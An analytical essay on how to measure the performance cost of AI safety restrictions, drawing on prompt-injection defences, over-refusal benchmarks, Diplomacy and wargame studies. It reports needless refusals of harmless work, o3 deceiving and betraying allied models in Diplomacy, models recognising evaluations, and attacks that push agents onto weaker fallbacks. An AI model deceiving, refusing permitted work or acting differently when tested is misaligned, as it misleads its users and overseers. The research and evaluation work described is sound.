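CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), is much stricter. One model sees only the user's request and writes a program to carry it out. A second model, which can't use tools, reads the untrusted text and extracts the pieces the program asks for. An email can therefore supply an address but can't add a step to the program. The software running the program tracks where each piece came from and checks it against security rules before anything leaves the system.

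With these guarantees, the system solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended one. That is a loss of 7 percentage points, or 8% in relative terms. The defended system also used nearly three times as much text, which costs money. Some of the lost performance is built into the design, because if a user asks the agent to do whatever an email requests, the plan can't be complete until the email has been read.

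Ninety-seven tasks is also a small sample for measuring a 7-point gap. The interval around the gap is plus or minus 11 points if the two scores are treated as unrelated samples. Comparing the results task by task would narrow it to about plus or minus 5 points if the defence made some tasks fail but never made a failing task succeed.

paddo collects newer figures from Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1 with the production safeguards on. On a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, the safeguards switched about half of the coding runs to Opus 4.8. In such tests, the user's request is usually harmless, and someone else has planted the dangerous text. If the same thing happens in real use, an attacker who fails to take over the agent can still switch its owner to a weaker model.

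In a test with a stronger attacker, the safeguards sent 64% of requests to a fallback model. Attacks succeeded only when the fallback model answered, and never in the 2,826 answers from Fable 5.1 itself. paddo concludes that the safety mechanism is the weakest part of the system. The comparison somewhat favors Fable 5.1, because the classifier sends the most suspicious requests to the fallback model. Sending identical requests to both models would show whether the fallback is easier to attack. But Anthropic's alignment tests also suggest that the fallbacks are a weakness. In those tests, Fable 5.1 with its fallbacks was slightly less aligned than Mythos 5.1 alone, because the fallback models answered some requests that Mythos would have refused.

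### Tests of needless refusal

Over-refusal benchmarks contain harmless requests that look dangerous. *XSTest*, which Röttger, Kirk and colleagues published in 2023, has 250 of them, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). It also includes 200 similar requests that a model should refuse, because otherwise a model that agreed to everything would get a perfect score.

XSTest tested the same model, Meta's Llama 2, with and without its default instructions, which stressed safety. The model fully refused 38% of the harmless requests with the instructions and 14% without them. The instructions therefore accounted for 24 percentage points of the refusals, and the model's training for most of the remaining 14.

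*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) is far larger, with 80,000 harmless AI-generated requests. It compares 32 models and finds that those that refuse toxic requests more often also tend to refuse harmless ones more often. This is a useful warning to developers, but it doesn't measure the effect of any particular restriction, because the models differ in almost everything.

For 2026 models, the main difficulty is knowing which part of the product was tested. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics. That result describes the model's own judgement, so it doesn't apply when Fable's separate classifier intervenes before the model responds.

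Because a refusal count doesn't measure the capability tax, over-refusal tests are most useful for finding the kinds of request for which a full paired test would be worth the money.

### Games with fixed scoring

Some games are scored by counting points or territory, so no adjudicator has to judge whether a plan should have worked.

*Do the Rewards Justify the Means?* (Pan, Chan and colleagues, 2023) introduced MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 text adventures with more than half a million scenes. An agent reads a scene and picks from a list of actions. It scores points for reaching goals in the story, while labels on the scenes record acts such as deception, theft and physical harm. The researchers compared language models with agents trained only to score points. They also tested both under restrictions, telling the language models to behave morally and giving the trained agents an "artificial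 conscience" that steered them away from actions it flagged as harmful.

The researchers found some tension between scoring points and behaving well, but also that steering could make agents much less harmful without making them incompetent. How many points an agent gives up by behaving well depends on the game's writer. A loyal agent loses many points if the writer rewards betrayal with a throne, and none if the writer likes happy endings. The writer's choices are like the adjudicator's notes in a matrix game, except that the agent has to find its way through the story, so nobody knows the result before play.

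Diplomacy is a better test of honesty because any disadvantage of being honest comes from the other players. Seven players, each representing a power from before the First World War, compete for control of Europe. They negotiate, write down their moves in secret and then reveal them all at once. There are no dice, and no rule forces anyone to keep a promise.

Kramár, Eccles and colleagues at DeepMind ran what is probably the cleanest experiment of this kind, in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy* (2022). Their agents negotiated through formal contracts about their next moves, without chatting, and the researchers varied whether an agent would honour its contracts. Agents that could make agreements beat agents that couldn't. But an agent that broke its agreements did better than agents that kept theirs, so honesty was a disadvantage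 in that setting.

The researchers then let the other agents punish cheats, and most of the cheats' advantage disappeared. The agents under the honesty restriction played no better than before, but their disadvantage shrank because their opponents behaved differently, an effect that a fixed list of tasks could not reveal.

The best-known Diplomacy agent shows much less about how honesty affects performance. Meta's Cicero, described in *Science* in 2022, played 40 online games against 82 people who didn't know they were facing an AI. It averaged 25.8% of the available score, while its opponents averaged 12.4%. To keep Cicero largely honest, Meta tied its messages to the moves it was planning at the time, though it could still change its plans later. Critics have argued that it deceived people anyway. The result shows that a mostly honest agent can win, but not whether lying would have helped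 it win more, because Meta didn't enter a version that was free to lie in the same league.

After two dozen more games between Cicero and people, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) concluded in *More Victories, Less Cooperation* that Cicero won through strategy and was poor at both deception and persuasion. This is a reason to doubt that Cicero would gain much from removing a restriction on lying.

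Language models now play Diplomacy without special training. Alex Duffy (2025) of the media company Every set 18 of them against one another in *We Made Top AI Models Compete in a Game of Diplomacy*. OpenAI's o3 did best, largely by deceiving its allies. In one game it helped persuade Claude Opus 4 to join a coalition by promising a four-way draw, which the rules didn't allow, and then betrayed it. The two models came from different companies and may have differed in skill at the game, so the result doesn't establish how much being nice hurts performance. Playing o3 against itself, with one copy instructed not to lie, would control for that difference.

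The same confusion can arise in more practical contests. In a Stanford course project, *Measuring Safety in Autonomous Penetration Testing*, Ho had four models look for security flaws in a simulated business website and a simulated water-treatment plant. Claude Haiku found 15 of the 21 known flaws, but the plant passed only 17% of the automatic checks that it was still working properly. Gemini Flash Lite found one flaw and disrupted nothing.

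Every model had received the same rules about avoiding damage, so the project can't show how much those rules reduced performance. Nor does it show that caution explains the 14-flaw difference, since Gemini may have been harmless because it was bad at the job. Ho also ran each model only once per scenario, so part of a model's apparent advantage in one setting over another could be luck. Ho rightly declines to treat the results as a ranking.

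### People, opponents and models that recognise a test

Benchmarks leave out the people who would reword a refused request or give up on it, and simulated people are an imperfect substitute. Anthropic tested whether a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards could run influence campaigns, and the model scored within the range associated with one of the company's risk thresholds. But Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated. For the same reason, simulated customers probably can't show how people respond to refusals.

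Testing against a fixed set of attacks creates a different problem, because a defence can seem effective, with little loss of performance, until attackers adapt to it. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted to each one. Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time, although the original papers had reported attack success close to zero for the majority. The original measurements of lost performance may still have been correct, but the defences gave much less protection than those papers suggested. Whether even good protection justifies the lost performance also depends on how often attacks occur.

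Researchers can build the opponent into the training instead. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) trained an attacking model and a defending model against each other. The attacker rewrites harmful and harmless requests. It earns a reward when the defender helps with a harmful request or evades a harmless one, so the defender has to learn to avoid both dangerous answers and needless refusals.

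Paulus and colleagues did not set the attacker's reward equal to the defender's loss, because the attacker could then have won by making the defender produce gibberish. They report that their method made a 7-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen harder to attack while maintaining or improving its usefulness. Because they compared the same model before and after training, the result is evidence that safety training need not make a model less useful, at least for small models and the tests they chose.

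The model may also detect that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models a mix of transcripts from tests and from real use. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would have picked out the test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Models have improved a great deal since then, so current ones may well score higher.

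Pairing protects against some of this. If a model changes its behavior in response to being tested by the same amount in both conditions, much of the effect may cancel when the tester subtracts one score from the other. It won't cancel if the restriction itself reveals the test. A long paragraph of safety rules at the start of a task could lead a model to treat the task as an evaluation and behave more cautiously than it would in real use. The tester would then blame the rules for a loss caused by the model's response to being tested.

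Testers can look in a model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, but this is becoming less dependable. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 to be among the best models it had tested at controlling what its reasoning shows. A more reliable check would be to take real tasks from a company's records and see whether the restriction lowers performance as much on those as on the benchmark.

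## Player incentives and the lack of real stakes

Players in an exercise know that it is an exercise. If the company in the game leaks a hospital's records, no patient suffers and the player faces no real consequences. This can make estimates of how much a safety restriction reduces AI performance too high or too low.

Suppose a team playing an AI company earns 90 points with a restricted agent and could earn 100 without the restriction. Removing the restriction also creates some chance of an accident, for which the team loses 60 points if the game counts accidents.

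| Game and player | Chance of an accident | Average score without the restriction | Apparent gain from removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game ignores accidents | Any | 100 | +10 |
| Game counts them, careful player | 5% | 97 | +7 |
| Game counts them, reckless player | 25% | 85 | −5 |
| Game counts them, player avoids all sensitive work | 0% | 92 | +2 |

The capability tax is 10 points in every row. A game or player that ignores harm makes removing the restriction look more valuable than it is. A reckless player can make the restriction's benefits seem to offset the lost capability. The player in the last row is so cautious with the unrestricted agent that they get little out of it. People recruited from AI safety circles, as many players of Intelligence Rising were, may be just as cautious and make a restriction's drawbacks look smaller than they are.

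### Playing for points

SIGNAL is a wargame about nuclear escalation, built by researchers at Sandia National Laboratories, the University of California, Berkeley, and elsewhere. Three players run fictional countries for five rounds and score points for infrastructure, resources and holding on to territory. Two of the countries have nuclear weapons. In *Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL*, Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues (2022) explain that they made a nuclear strike cost about as much as other military moves because a built-in penalty would have biased the behaviour they wanted to study.

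Reddie and Goldblum (2023) analysed 425 of these games in *Evidence of the unthinkable*. Their published coefficients imply that players used nuclear weapons in about 73% of the games. In the International Crisis Wargame, where teams play a national cabinet with no score and no live opponent, only 9 of the 97 teams that faced the more severe crisis used them.

Much of that gap may come from counting by game, because a SIGNAL game gives two armed players five chances each. If those chances were independent, 73% per game would be about 12% per player per round, not far above the cabinet teams' 9%. Playing for points may still have raised the SIGNAL rate, because the cabinet teams were facing an invasion and most SIGNAL rounds began with something less serious.

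Players who know when a game will end may also do things in the last round that they would otherwise avoid, since nobody can retaliate. Reddie and Goldblum reran their analysis without the last round, which lets us check this. About 156 games reached the last round without nuclear use, and players used nuclear weapons in 41 of those, or 26%. The average for earlier rounds was about 22%, if every game lasted five rounds. Nuclear use was therefore only slightly more likely in the last round, if at all.

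The problem could be worse in a game about AI companies, because the harm from a missing safeguard may take months to appear. A team that drops its safeguards on the final turn gets the extra output, and the game ends before the team faces any consequences.

Players also exploit rules. Letchford and colleagues realised that fixed time limits in the board version of SIGNAL would let someone lay out an overwhelming attack too late in a planning phase for anyone to react. If an AI exercise counted delays only in whole turns, teams would have an incentive to schedule their restricted work so that the delay never crossed into the next turn, and the restriction would appear not to slow them down.

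Some players ignore the score. A few in SIGNAL tried to arrange a peaceful three-way tie, which the scoring made impossible, while others provoked people for fun or used nuclear weapons at random. This mostly adds noise over hundreds of games, but one such player could decide the result of an exercise with four teams.

### Wanting a particular answer

Players may also give the answer they think the organiser wants, or the one that supports their own view. They might say that a filter ruins performance when the organiser is a company that wants to relax it, or that they didn't notice the filter when the organiser is a safety institute. An engineer who is tired of refusals can bring them up on every turn.

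Direct evidence that players try to please a wargame's sponsor is hard to find. The Atlantic Council describes a framework called "Wargame Pathologies", which lists participants, culture and audience among the elements whose weaknesses can make a game fail. The framework gives a reason to look for the problem but doesn't measure how large it is.

Simpler experiments provide better evidence. In *The effects of financial incentives in experiments*, Camerer and Hogarth (1999) reviewed 74 studies that varied how much participants earned for their performance. In one, 31% of people said they would buy a juicer, some chocolate or a calculator when the question was hypothetical, but only 9% bought when the offer was real. Camerer and Hogarth suggest that people may say yes to please the experimenter.

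SIGNAL's designers tried to keep outside loyalties out of the game. In early tests, even a superficial resemblance between a fictional country and a real one changed how people played, so they redrew the map and avoided obvious colours such as red for an enemy. They also thought that anonymous online play might free people from expectations about how someone from their organisation should act. An exercise that names its companies "OpenAI" and "Anthropic" would have the problem they tried to avoid, because players would bring in their existing beliefs about both companies.

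### Real choices and imagined ones

Paying people for good performance has less effect than economists tend to assume. In Camerer and Hogarth's review, the most common result was no effect on average performance, although pay often reduced the variation in results.

Choices with no right answer are more relevant here, since whether to accept a safety restriction is often such a choice. Among the studies of risky choices that the review counted, higher stakes made people more cautious in eight, bolder in two and no different in three. People dividing money between themselves and someone else usually kept more when the money was real. Camerer and Hogarth interpret these results to mean that unpaid people like to appear bold and generous.

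These two tendencies would have opposite effects in a role-play about AI, because a bold player would drop a safeguard to win a contract, while a generous one would give up revenue to protect the public. The review is also fairly informal. Its authors included the studies they knew of and counted results without pooling them, and they invite readers to treat their conclusions as conjectures.

Economists have studied one kind of exaggeration more thoroughly. "Hypothetical bias" is the gap between what people say they would pay and what they do pay, and *Understanding hypothetical bias* (2018) draws on 131 studies of it. Estimates of its size vary a lot:

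- *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* puts the average at 21%, with a larger bias for expensive products.
- *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, which uses 462 observations from 87 studies, finds that people overstate by a factor of two.
- *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods* reports a simple average of 3.2 times and a pooled estimate of 1.79 times. Individual ratios ran from 0.7 to 11.8, so some groups paid more than they had said they would.

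If players acting as an AI company say they would give up 10% of performance for safety, dividing by 1.21 gives 8.3% and dividing by two gives 5%. But these corrections come mostly from studies of people valuing goods for themselves, and may not apply to people pretending to run a company. They also apply only to the performance loss that players say they would accept, not to the loss that safety restrictions actually cause.

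A game can make choices feel more consequential even when nothing real is at stake. Reddie and Goldblum used a survey and the game SIGNAL to test whether people use nuclear weapons more often when they also have smaller, more specialised ones. Among the 208 survey respondents, adding these weapons raised the share who recommended nuclear use from 33% to 64%. In SIGNAL, the rate of nuclear use hardly changed, from 72.7% to 73.1%. Allowing for chance, the game's result is compatible with anything from a 9-point fall to an 8-point rise, which rules out an effect as large as the survey's.

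Survey respondents could tick as many options as they liked. When Reddie and Goldblum counted only each person's top recommendation, the increase was from about 9% to 15%, small enough to be due to chance. In the game, a player who spends money on one move has less for another. The comparison isn't perfect, because nuclear use was already so common in the game that it had less room to rise. Still, asking staff to tick every way a safeguard would hurt them will probably produce a longer list than making them work around it with a limited budget.

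### Experts and other players

Recruitment would matter much less if experts and amateurs made the same choices. Reddie and Goldblum found that women's odds of using nuclear weapons first were about 28% lower than men's. People who said they knew about nuclear issues had odds about 26% lower than others, though that result is statistically weaker. Experience working in national security made no clear difference.

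The results for using nuclear weapons at any point are less informative about individual players. The player-level coefficients for the new weapons are identical to those for whole games, so the analysis seems to have counted every game twice, once for each armed player.

Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford's Hoover Institution told The Record that her wargames had included former heads of state, military cyber officers and leaders of AI companies, so she could ask whether cyber experts play differently from nuclear experts. In the severe crisis of the International Crisis Wargame, which Schneider and colleagues ran, 6 of the 48 teams with a nuclear expert used nuclear weapons, compared with 3 of the 49 without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Almost the same share of each group put their nuclear forces on alert (81% and 82%).

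In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) put 214 national security experts into 48 teams for a fictional crisis between the United States and China. They had no amateurs for comparison, but they found that a team's first move helped predict its second. Teams that acted aggressively in the first move did so again in the second 94% of the time, compared with 65% for teams that had tried to de-escalate. If an AI company's team is similarly consistent, its six decisions in a game are not six independent pieces of evidence about a restriction.

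The same study gave the scenario to OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which had to simulate whole teams. Describing every player as a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath made no statistically significant difference to the choices. These models are now very old, and newer ones may do much better. But an organiser who wants to replace a varied group of people with simulated players should first check that changing the players' descriptions changes how they play.

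### The case for role-play

Despite these problems, there is evidence that role-play can predict what people do in real conflicts. Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher, asked different groups to forecast the decisions made in conflicts whose outcomes were known. Some people used only their judgement. Others took part in what Green calls "simulated interaction". They read short descriptions of their roles and an account of the situation, then acted out the dispute, and their decision served as the forecast.

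Green (2004), in *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement*, reports results for eight conflicts:

| Method | Forecasts | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Game theorists | 102 | 31% |
| Students using their own judgement | 357 | 32% |
| Simulated interaction | 105 | 62% |

Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, found that experts who used no formal method were also right about a third of the time. Forecasters who systematically compared the conflict with similar past ones were right 45% of the time. Neither expertise nor working together seemed to improve accuracy, so the role-players probably didn't succeed just because they worked in groups.

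J. Scott Armstrong of the Wharton School, a long-time advocate of role-playing, told Knowledge at Wharton that role-playing by 352 students raised accuracy across an earlier set of five conflicts from 27%, no better than chance, to 61%. Accuracy improved for all five. *Role Playing* (2020) gives a more famous example. Senior American officers used role-play to test the bombing of North Vietnam and found that limited bombing would fail. The president and his advisers still chose limited bombing, which failed as the role-play had predicted.

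According to *Role Play Works*, Erev and colleagues and Goodwin responded that game theory might suit some kinds of conflict better. Green's later set of eight conflicts included three new ones, and the overall results barely changed. In *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, Armstrong (2002) argued that the design of Green's original study had, if anything, favoured the game theorists. On that view, role-play probably reduces errors by more than the 44% that the study found.

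Eight conflicts is still a small sample, however many people forecast each one. In the original study of six conflicts, the role-players did worse than the game theorists on one, which concerned a drug company's policy on Panalba, an antibiotic that regulators wanted off the market. A single case is weak evidence, but this conflict is probably the most similar to an AI company deciding whether to restrict a product.

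### From decisions to performance

Even if role-players are good at forecasting decisions, that skill may not help them estimate a capability tax. Green's participants had to reach one of a few possible outcomes, and the exercise partly reproduced the pressures that shaped the real decision. For example, a student playing a union negotiator can feel the pressure of a strike threat. But playing an AI company doesn't show how often a classifier will misread a request about chemistry, which has to be measured by running the classifier.

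Role-play is more promising where the loss depends on how people respond. Suppose tests show that a filter blocks 12 tasks in every 100 that the agent would otherwise have completed. If staff reword their requests, they recover nine and lose three. If they stop using the agent for that kind of work, they lose all 12. A role-play with real employees could help predict which they will do. If they reword in six sessions out of ten and give up in the other four, the expected loss is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 12 = 6.6 tasks.

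The figures of 3 and 12 come from testing the system, and only the 0.6 comes from the players. The 0.6 is also uncertain, because Green's studies measured how often forecasts were right, not whether a decision made in 60% of sessions happens 60% of the time in reality. Researchers could check this by staging role-plays about past restrictions whose effects on users are already known, without telling the players the outcomes.

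### Pay, prizes and practice

Organisers can pay players according to how well they serve their role, so that the person playing the hospital loses money if its records leak. This should discourage careless play. The sums needn't be large, because in Camerer and Hogarth's review, introducing a little performance pay had an effect more often than raising it from a little to a lot. In one of the studies reviewed, higher pay left the average answer unchanged but halved the standard deviation. A reduction of that size would let an organiser estimate the average just as precisely with a quarter as many players.

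But the organiser has to decide how much money each harm is worth. If a player earns $1 for each finished task and loses $50 for a leak, the player gains on average by removing a restriction whenever each extra task this allows adds less than a 2% risk of a leak. If players respond perfectly to these incentives, their choices will reflect the exchange rate the organiser chose, much as dice rolls reflect the odds an adjudicator chose.

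Pay also can't make up for missing knowledge. METR offered the economists money for accuracy, but they still badly misjudged its first trial. Pay can even make performance worse. In one experiment from the review, people predicted which students would win honours and were given a formula that was right 70% of the time. Unpaid participants mostly used it and got 66% right, while those paid for each correct answer tended to abandon it and got 63%. *Experimental methods* adds that small payments can undermine people's own motivation to do well.

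Real losses are harder to arrange, because university ethics committees object to taking participants' money. An organiser can hand out $100 at the start and take some of it back, but players know they won't leave poorer than they came.

Paying only the winner is riskier than paying each player for their own results, because it can encourage teams to gamble. Suppose ten teams compete for one prize. Keeping the safeguards earns 70 points for certain, while dropping them earns 100 points half the time and 20 the other half, an average of 60. Keeping the safeguards gives the better average, but a team that wants the prize will drop them, because 70 points will almost certainly lose if the others gamble. Camerer and Hogarth note that economists avoid such tournaments for this reason, although nobody had tested the effect very carefully.

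Reputation could replace some of the money as an incentive. An organiser could ask players to forecast how much the safety restrictions will reduce the agent's performance, run the agent afterwards and publish how close each person came. This rewards accuracy without requiring anyone to assign a monetary value to harm. It would be better to keep players' moves anonymous, though, because employees may not want to be seen switching off their employer's safety rules, even in a game.

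Practice may affect how people play as much as money does. Camerer and Hogarth estimate that one session of experience has roughly the same effect as at least tripling the pay, and one auction study put the effect as high as that of multiplying pay by twenty. SIGNAL's designers added a practice round and found that players made fewer poor choices at the start of the real game. But practice also teaches people which rules they can exploit, so the measured tax might fall between the first session and the third only because the teams have learned the game.

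Researchers sometimes warn people about hypothetical bias before asking what they would pay, which helps a little. According to *Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual Hypothetical Bias* (2019), which covers 67 studies, the warning lowers stated values by about 20% on average. If people would have stated twice the true value without the warning, they would still state 1.6 times the true value with it.

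Mixing players from different backgrounds is worth doing, but it doesn't make their biases cancel. Suppose the true tax is 10%, people from a safety team estimate 4% and product managers estimate 20%. The average is 12% with equal numbers of each, but 7.2% if four-fifths of the players come from the safety team. Publishing only the average hides how much it depends on who was recruited, so the report on the exercise should give each group's estimate separately.

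## How the scenario shapes the result

The designer decides what work comes up, how often attackers strike, when the game ends and what players may do after a refusal. These choices can raise the measured capability tax, lower it or make it negative, even when the players are careful and well paid.

### The mix of tasks

Imagine two designers who build exercises around three tasks from the student cyber-defence competition that Campbell and colleagues studied: system hardening, which models refused 43.8% of the time, malware analysis (34.3%) and log analysis (0%). One writes a quiet week, with 10% hardening, 10% malware analysis and 80% log analysis. The expected refusal rate is:

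0.1 × 43.8 + 0.1 × 34.3 + 0.8 × 0 = 7.8%

The other writes a crisis scenario with a 40/40/20 split and gets 31.2%. Both exercises use the same models and safeguards, and both weeks are plausible, but the second produces four times as many refusals.

Testers of Fable 5 got similarly varied results in June 2026. Anthropic reported that the model's safeguards triggered in under 5% of real sessions. Artificial Analysis (2026), a testing firm, saw them trigger in about 8% of the tasks in its index, mostly on science questions. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the figure was about 35% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, and nearly 100% on Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions. All four figures could be right, partly because they don't count the same thing. A session with 50 requests counts once whether the safeguards trigger on one request or all 50.

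Details that a designer might choose for convenience can affect the result as much as the subject does. The biology software company LatchBio ran Fable 5.1 on its own tests 10,552 times. The model never refused tasks about laboratory species such as mice and zebrafish, but it refused some harmless-looking work on interpreting human genomes. An exercise about a mouse laboratory could therefore show a much smaller performance loss from safety restrictions than one about a hospital.

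The software that connected the model to its tools also affected refusal rates. On one benchmark, Fable 5.1 refused 16.8% of the time with one such program and 49.3% with another. The older Opus 5 refused more often with the first program on most of the tests, so there is no standard correction.

### How often attacks occur

Some restrictions reduce performance in ordinary conditions but improve it when someone attacks the system. Let a be the share of tasks under attack. Without an attack, the unrestricted system succeeds at a rate u0 and the restricted one at u1. Under attack, the rates are v0 and v1. Then:

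tax = (1 − a) × (u0 − u1) − a × (v1 − v0)

The restriction breaks even when the tax is zero:

a = (u0 − u1) / ((u0 − u1) + (v1 − v0))

If a restriction lowers ordinary success from 80% to 72% but raises success under attack from 30% to 62%, the break-even attack rate is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.32), or 20%.

| Share of tasks under attack | Capability tax |
|---|---|
| 0% | 8 points |
| 5% | 6 points |
| 20% | 0 |
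| 50% | −12 points |

A designer who wants an exciting exercise will probably include plenty of attacks, which makes the restriction look better. Pooling a benchmark's results can introduce the same bias. For example, a simple average over AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security tests would treat 87% of the work as under attack.

The formula counts only the user's unfinished tasks. If a successful attack also does damage as bad as ten unfinished tasks, and the restriction prevents such an attack in 40% of the tasks under attack, the restriction is worth having once a reaches 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.32 + 4), or 1.8%. This damage isn't part of the capability tax, but anyone deciding whether to accept the tax should count it.

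A fixed attack rate also assumes that attackers ignore how well defended their targets are. If they attack 30% of the unrestricted system's tasks but only 10% of the restricted system's, the success rates become 65% and 71%, so the restricted system does better by 6 points. Live opponents could reveal such a shift if the rules let them choose their targets.

### How long the exercise lasts

A safeguard usually slows work from the first day, while the accident it prevents may be years away. Suppose a safeguard loses a company two tasks a month but removes a 1% monthly risk of an accident that would lose it 300 tasks. On average it saves three tasks a month, one more than it loses. But in a game covering three months, a company without the safeguard has a 97% chance of avoiding an accident, and the safeguard then appears to have lost six tasks with no benefit.

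Running hundreds of games would correct this, but only for accidents whose damage appears before the game ends. A very long horizon has the opposite problem. In Intelligence Rising, each turn covers two years, so a two-week delay would not show up.

The length of each task matters too. Fable 5.1 refused all of LatchBio's long-horizon tasks. Outside the biosecurity tests, most refusals came after the model had started its analysis, typically after four commands. If every step had an independent 1% chance of triggering a safeguard, a 10-step job would be interrupted about 10% of the time and a 100-step job about 63% of the time. A test made of short questions would miss most of these interruptions.

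The starting date can also change the result. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the model by weeks or months. In an exercise that starts on launch day, the broad filter looks like a pure loss. Compared with the delay it avoided, in an exercise that started earlier, the filter would look like a gain for most users, though not for biologists.

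### What players may do after a refusal

Anthropic says on a help page that after a refusal, users can edit the message and try again, continue with a weaker model or, for defensive security work, apply for verified access. It also says that after an automatic switch, the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user changes it back. One refusal can therefore make later, harmless work worse. A test that opens a new session for every task won't detect this effect.

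An exercise that forbids these workarounds will overstate the tax, while one that allows them but ignores the time they take will understate it. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) shows how much the rule can matter. SRE Bench is named after site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running. Fable 5.1 scored 22.90% on it when weaker models took over after refusals, but 10.69% when Vals AI counted every task that needed such help as a failure. On the firm's overall index, the same change lowered the score only from 67.87% to 66.85%.

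These figures allow a rough estimate of the capability tax. The weaker models helped with 195 of the 262 SRE Bench tasks, so Fable 5.1 did 67 alone, and the scores imply that it solved 28 of those, or 42%. If an unrestricted version would also have solved 42% of the other 195, the tax is 19 points with the fallback and 31 without it. But the refused tasks may have been harder or easier than the rest, and only a test of the unrestricted model could show how many it would solve.

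### Millennium Challenge 2002

Organisers can also change a result after play begins, as in the well-documented case of the US military exercise Millennium Challenge 2002. U.S. Joint Forces Command ran it that summer to assess a new way of fighting called "rapid decisive operations". The exercise involved more than 13,500 personnel, used both real and simulated forces, and cost $250 million according to the National Security Archive (2024). The scenario was set in 2007 and had an American side, Blue, facing the forces of a rogue general, Red, commanded by retired Marine lieutenant general Paul Van Riper.

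Van Riper attacked first and beat the simulated fleet within ten minutes. OODA Loop, drawing on the newsletter Inside the Pentagon, describes an attack on a fleet of 16 ships, but another account reports 19 ships sunk.

According to Van Riper's *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), a retired naval officer judged that Blue's losses included major warships and four amphibious ships. The exercise's control group then ruled that Blue had lost only four ships, none of them major warships or amphibious ships. Van Riper writes that the group worked backwards from the "minimal ships needed" for Blue to carry on.

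From 29 July, the exercise director bypassed Van Riper and gave orders directly to Red's staff. One order was for Red's air defences to switch on their radars and absorb Blue's strikes, with a plan to turn off whatever survived. A week later, the control group had Red's troops surrender two of four disputed islands because Blue couldn't gather enough force to attack them all. Van Riper found it hard to see how anyone could assess the concepts using scripted events.

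General Kernan, who headed Joint Forces Command, gave an opposing account at a Pentagon briefing (*Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned*, 2002). The real ships had to stay in coastal training lanes, and the simulation copied their positions. This put the fleet in sight of the enemy's shore, when the Navy would normally fight from over the horizon. Staff had also turned off the ships' simulated self-defences because they kept firing at commercial traffic. Red's victory may therefore have depended heavily on the scenario too.

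Van Riper's report discusses a related fault, which kept Blue's missiles from intercepting those launched from aircraft. When the naval officer removed every hit by an air-launched missile, Blue's losses fell by only one ship. That weakens Kernan's explanation somewhat, but it doesn't show what would have happened at normal range with every defence working.

The two also differ over chemical weapons. Van Riper planned to use sarin, a nerve agent, if Blue invaded the mainland. By his own account, the director refused because this didn't fit the character Van Riper was playing, and the organisers turned down a later request, citing secrecy. Kernan told reporters that the real transport planes were available for only 36 hours, so the troops couldn't wait for contaminated ground to clear. All three reasons may be true, but anyone judging the ruling afterwards would want to know which one decided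 it.

Kernan emphatically denied that the organisers had settled the outcome in advance. Afterwards, Joint Forces Command put forward only two of its four main concepts and said the others needed more work. It probably would not have done this if the exercise had existed only to approve them. In October 2002, the U.S. Naval Institute said people still disagreed about whether the organisers had scripted Blue's win. It recalled a clearer case, a Japanese war game before the Battle of Midway in which umpires cancelled the sinking of several carriers to avoid offending the officers who had planned the battle.

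Refloating a fleet is reasonable if thousands of people still have training to do, but it does harm when the result after the restart replaces the one before it. Suppose an AI company with a strict filter loses its main customer in the first turn of three games out of ten. It ends with 30 points in those games and 90 in the others, an average of 72. If the organisers restore the customer each time so that play can continue, the average becomes 90. Compared with an unrestricted company that scores 95, the measured performance loss falls from 23 points to 5.

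### Scenarios built to find failures

Designers can fairly argue that a scenario doesn't have to be representative if its purpose is to find failures. Anthropic says the tasks in one of its tests of Fable 5's safeguards are mostly simple and don't represent real cyber usage.

This defence works if the conclusion is only that a failure can happen. A single refusal to interpret a patient's genome shows that a filter can block such work. An extreme scenario can also give an upper limit, because if restrictions lower scores by 12 points on the worst-affected tasks, they can't lower the average over all tasks by more than that. The defence doesn't justify using the 12 points as an estimate for ordinary work, where the drop may be smaller.

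An exercise's result is also less informative if an unrealistic part of the scenario caused the failure. Red's attack would be a real discovery if it could sink a fleet at normal range, but much less of one if it worked only because the ships were just off the beach. Organisers could find out by moving the ships, changing nothing else and running the attack again. Kernan said this is why he would rather test concepts in simulation, where organisers can stop, change a setting and repeat the run. With real troops and borrowed planes, they usually get one attempt.

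### Making the result depend less on the designer

The simplest remedy is to run several scenarios and publish the whole range. Dstl's fixed-odds game *Contested*, for example, comes with four scenarios. Under this approach, the two cyber-defence weeks above would be reported as 7.8% and 31.2%, each with its task mix. Where possible, the scenarios should differ in one respect at a time. If one has both more attacks and a longer horizon than another, nobody can tell which difference raised the tax.

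Results for each kind of task are more useful than a single average because readers can weight them by their own work. For an overall figure, the weights should come from records of real use, but records made after a restriction undercount the tasks that users have stopped requesting. If hardening made up 10% of requests before a filter was introduced and half of those users stopped asking, it would make up only about 5% of requests afterwards. Weights based on the later records would hide much of the loss. Records from before the restriction are better if the work hasn't changed much since.

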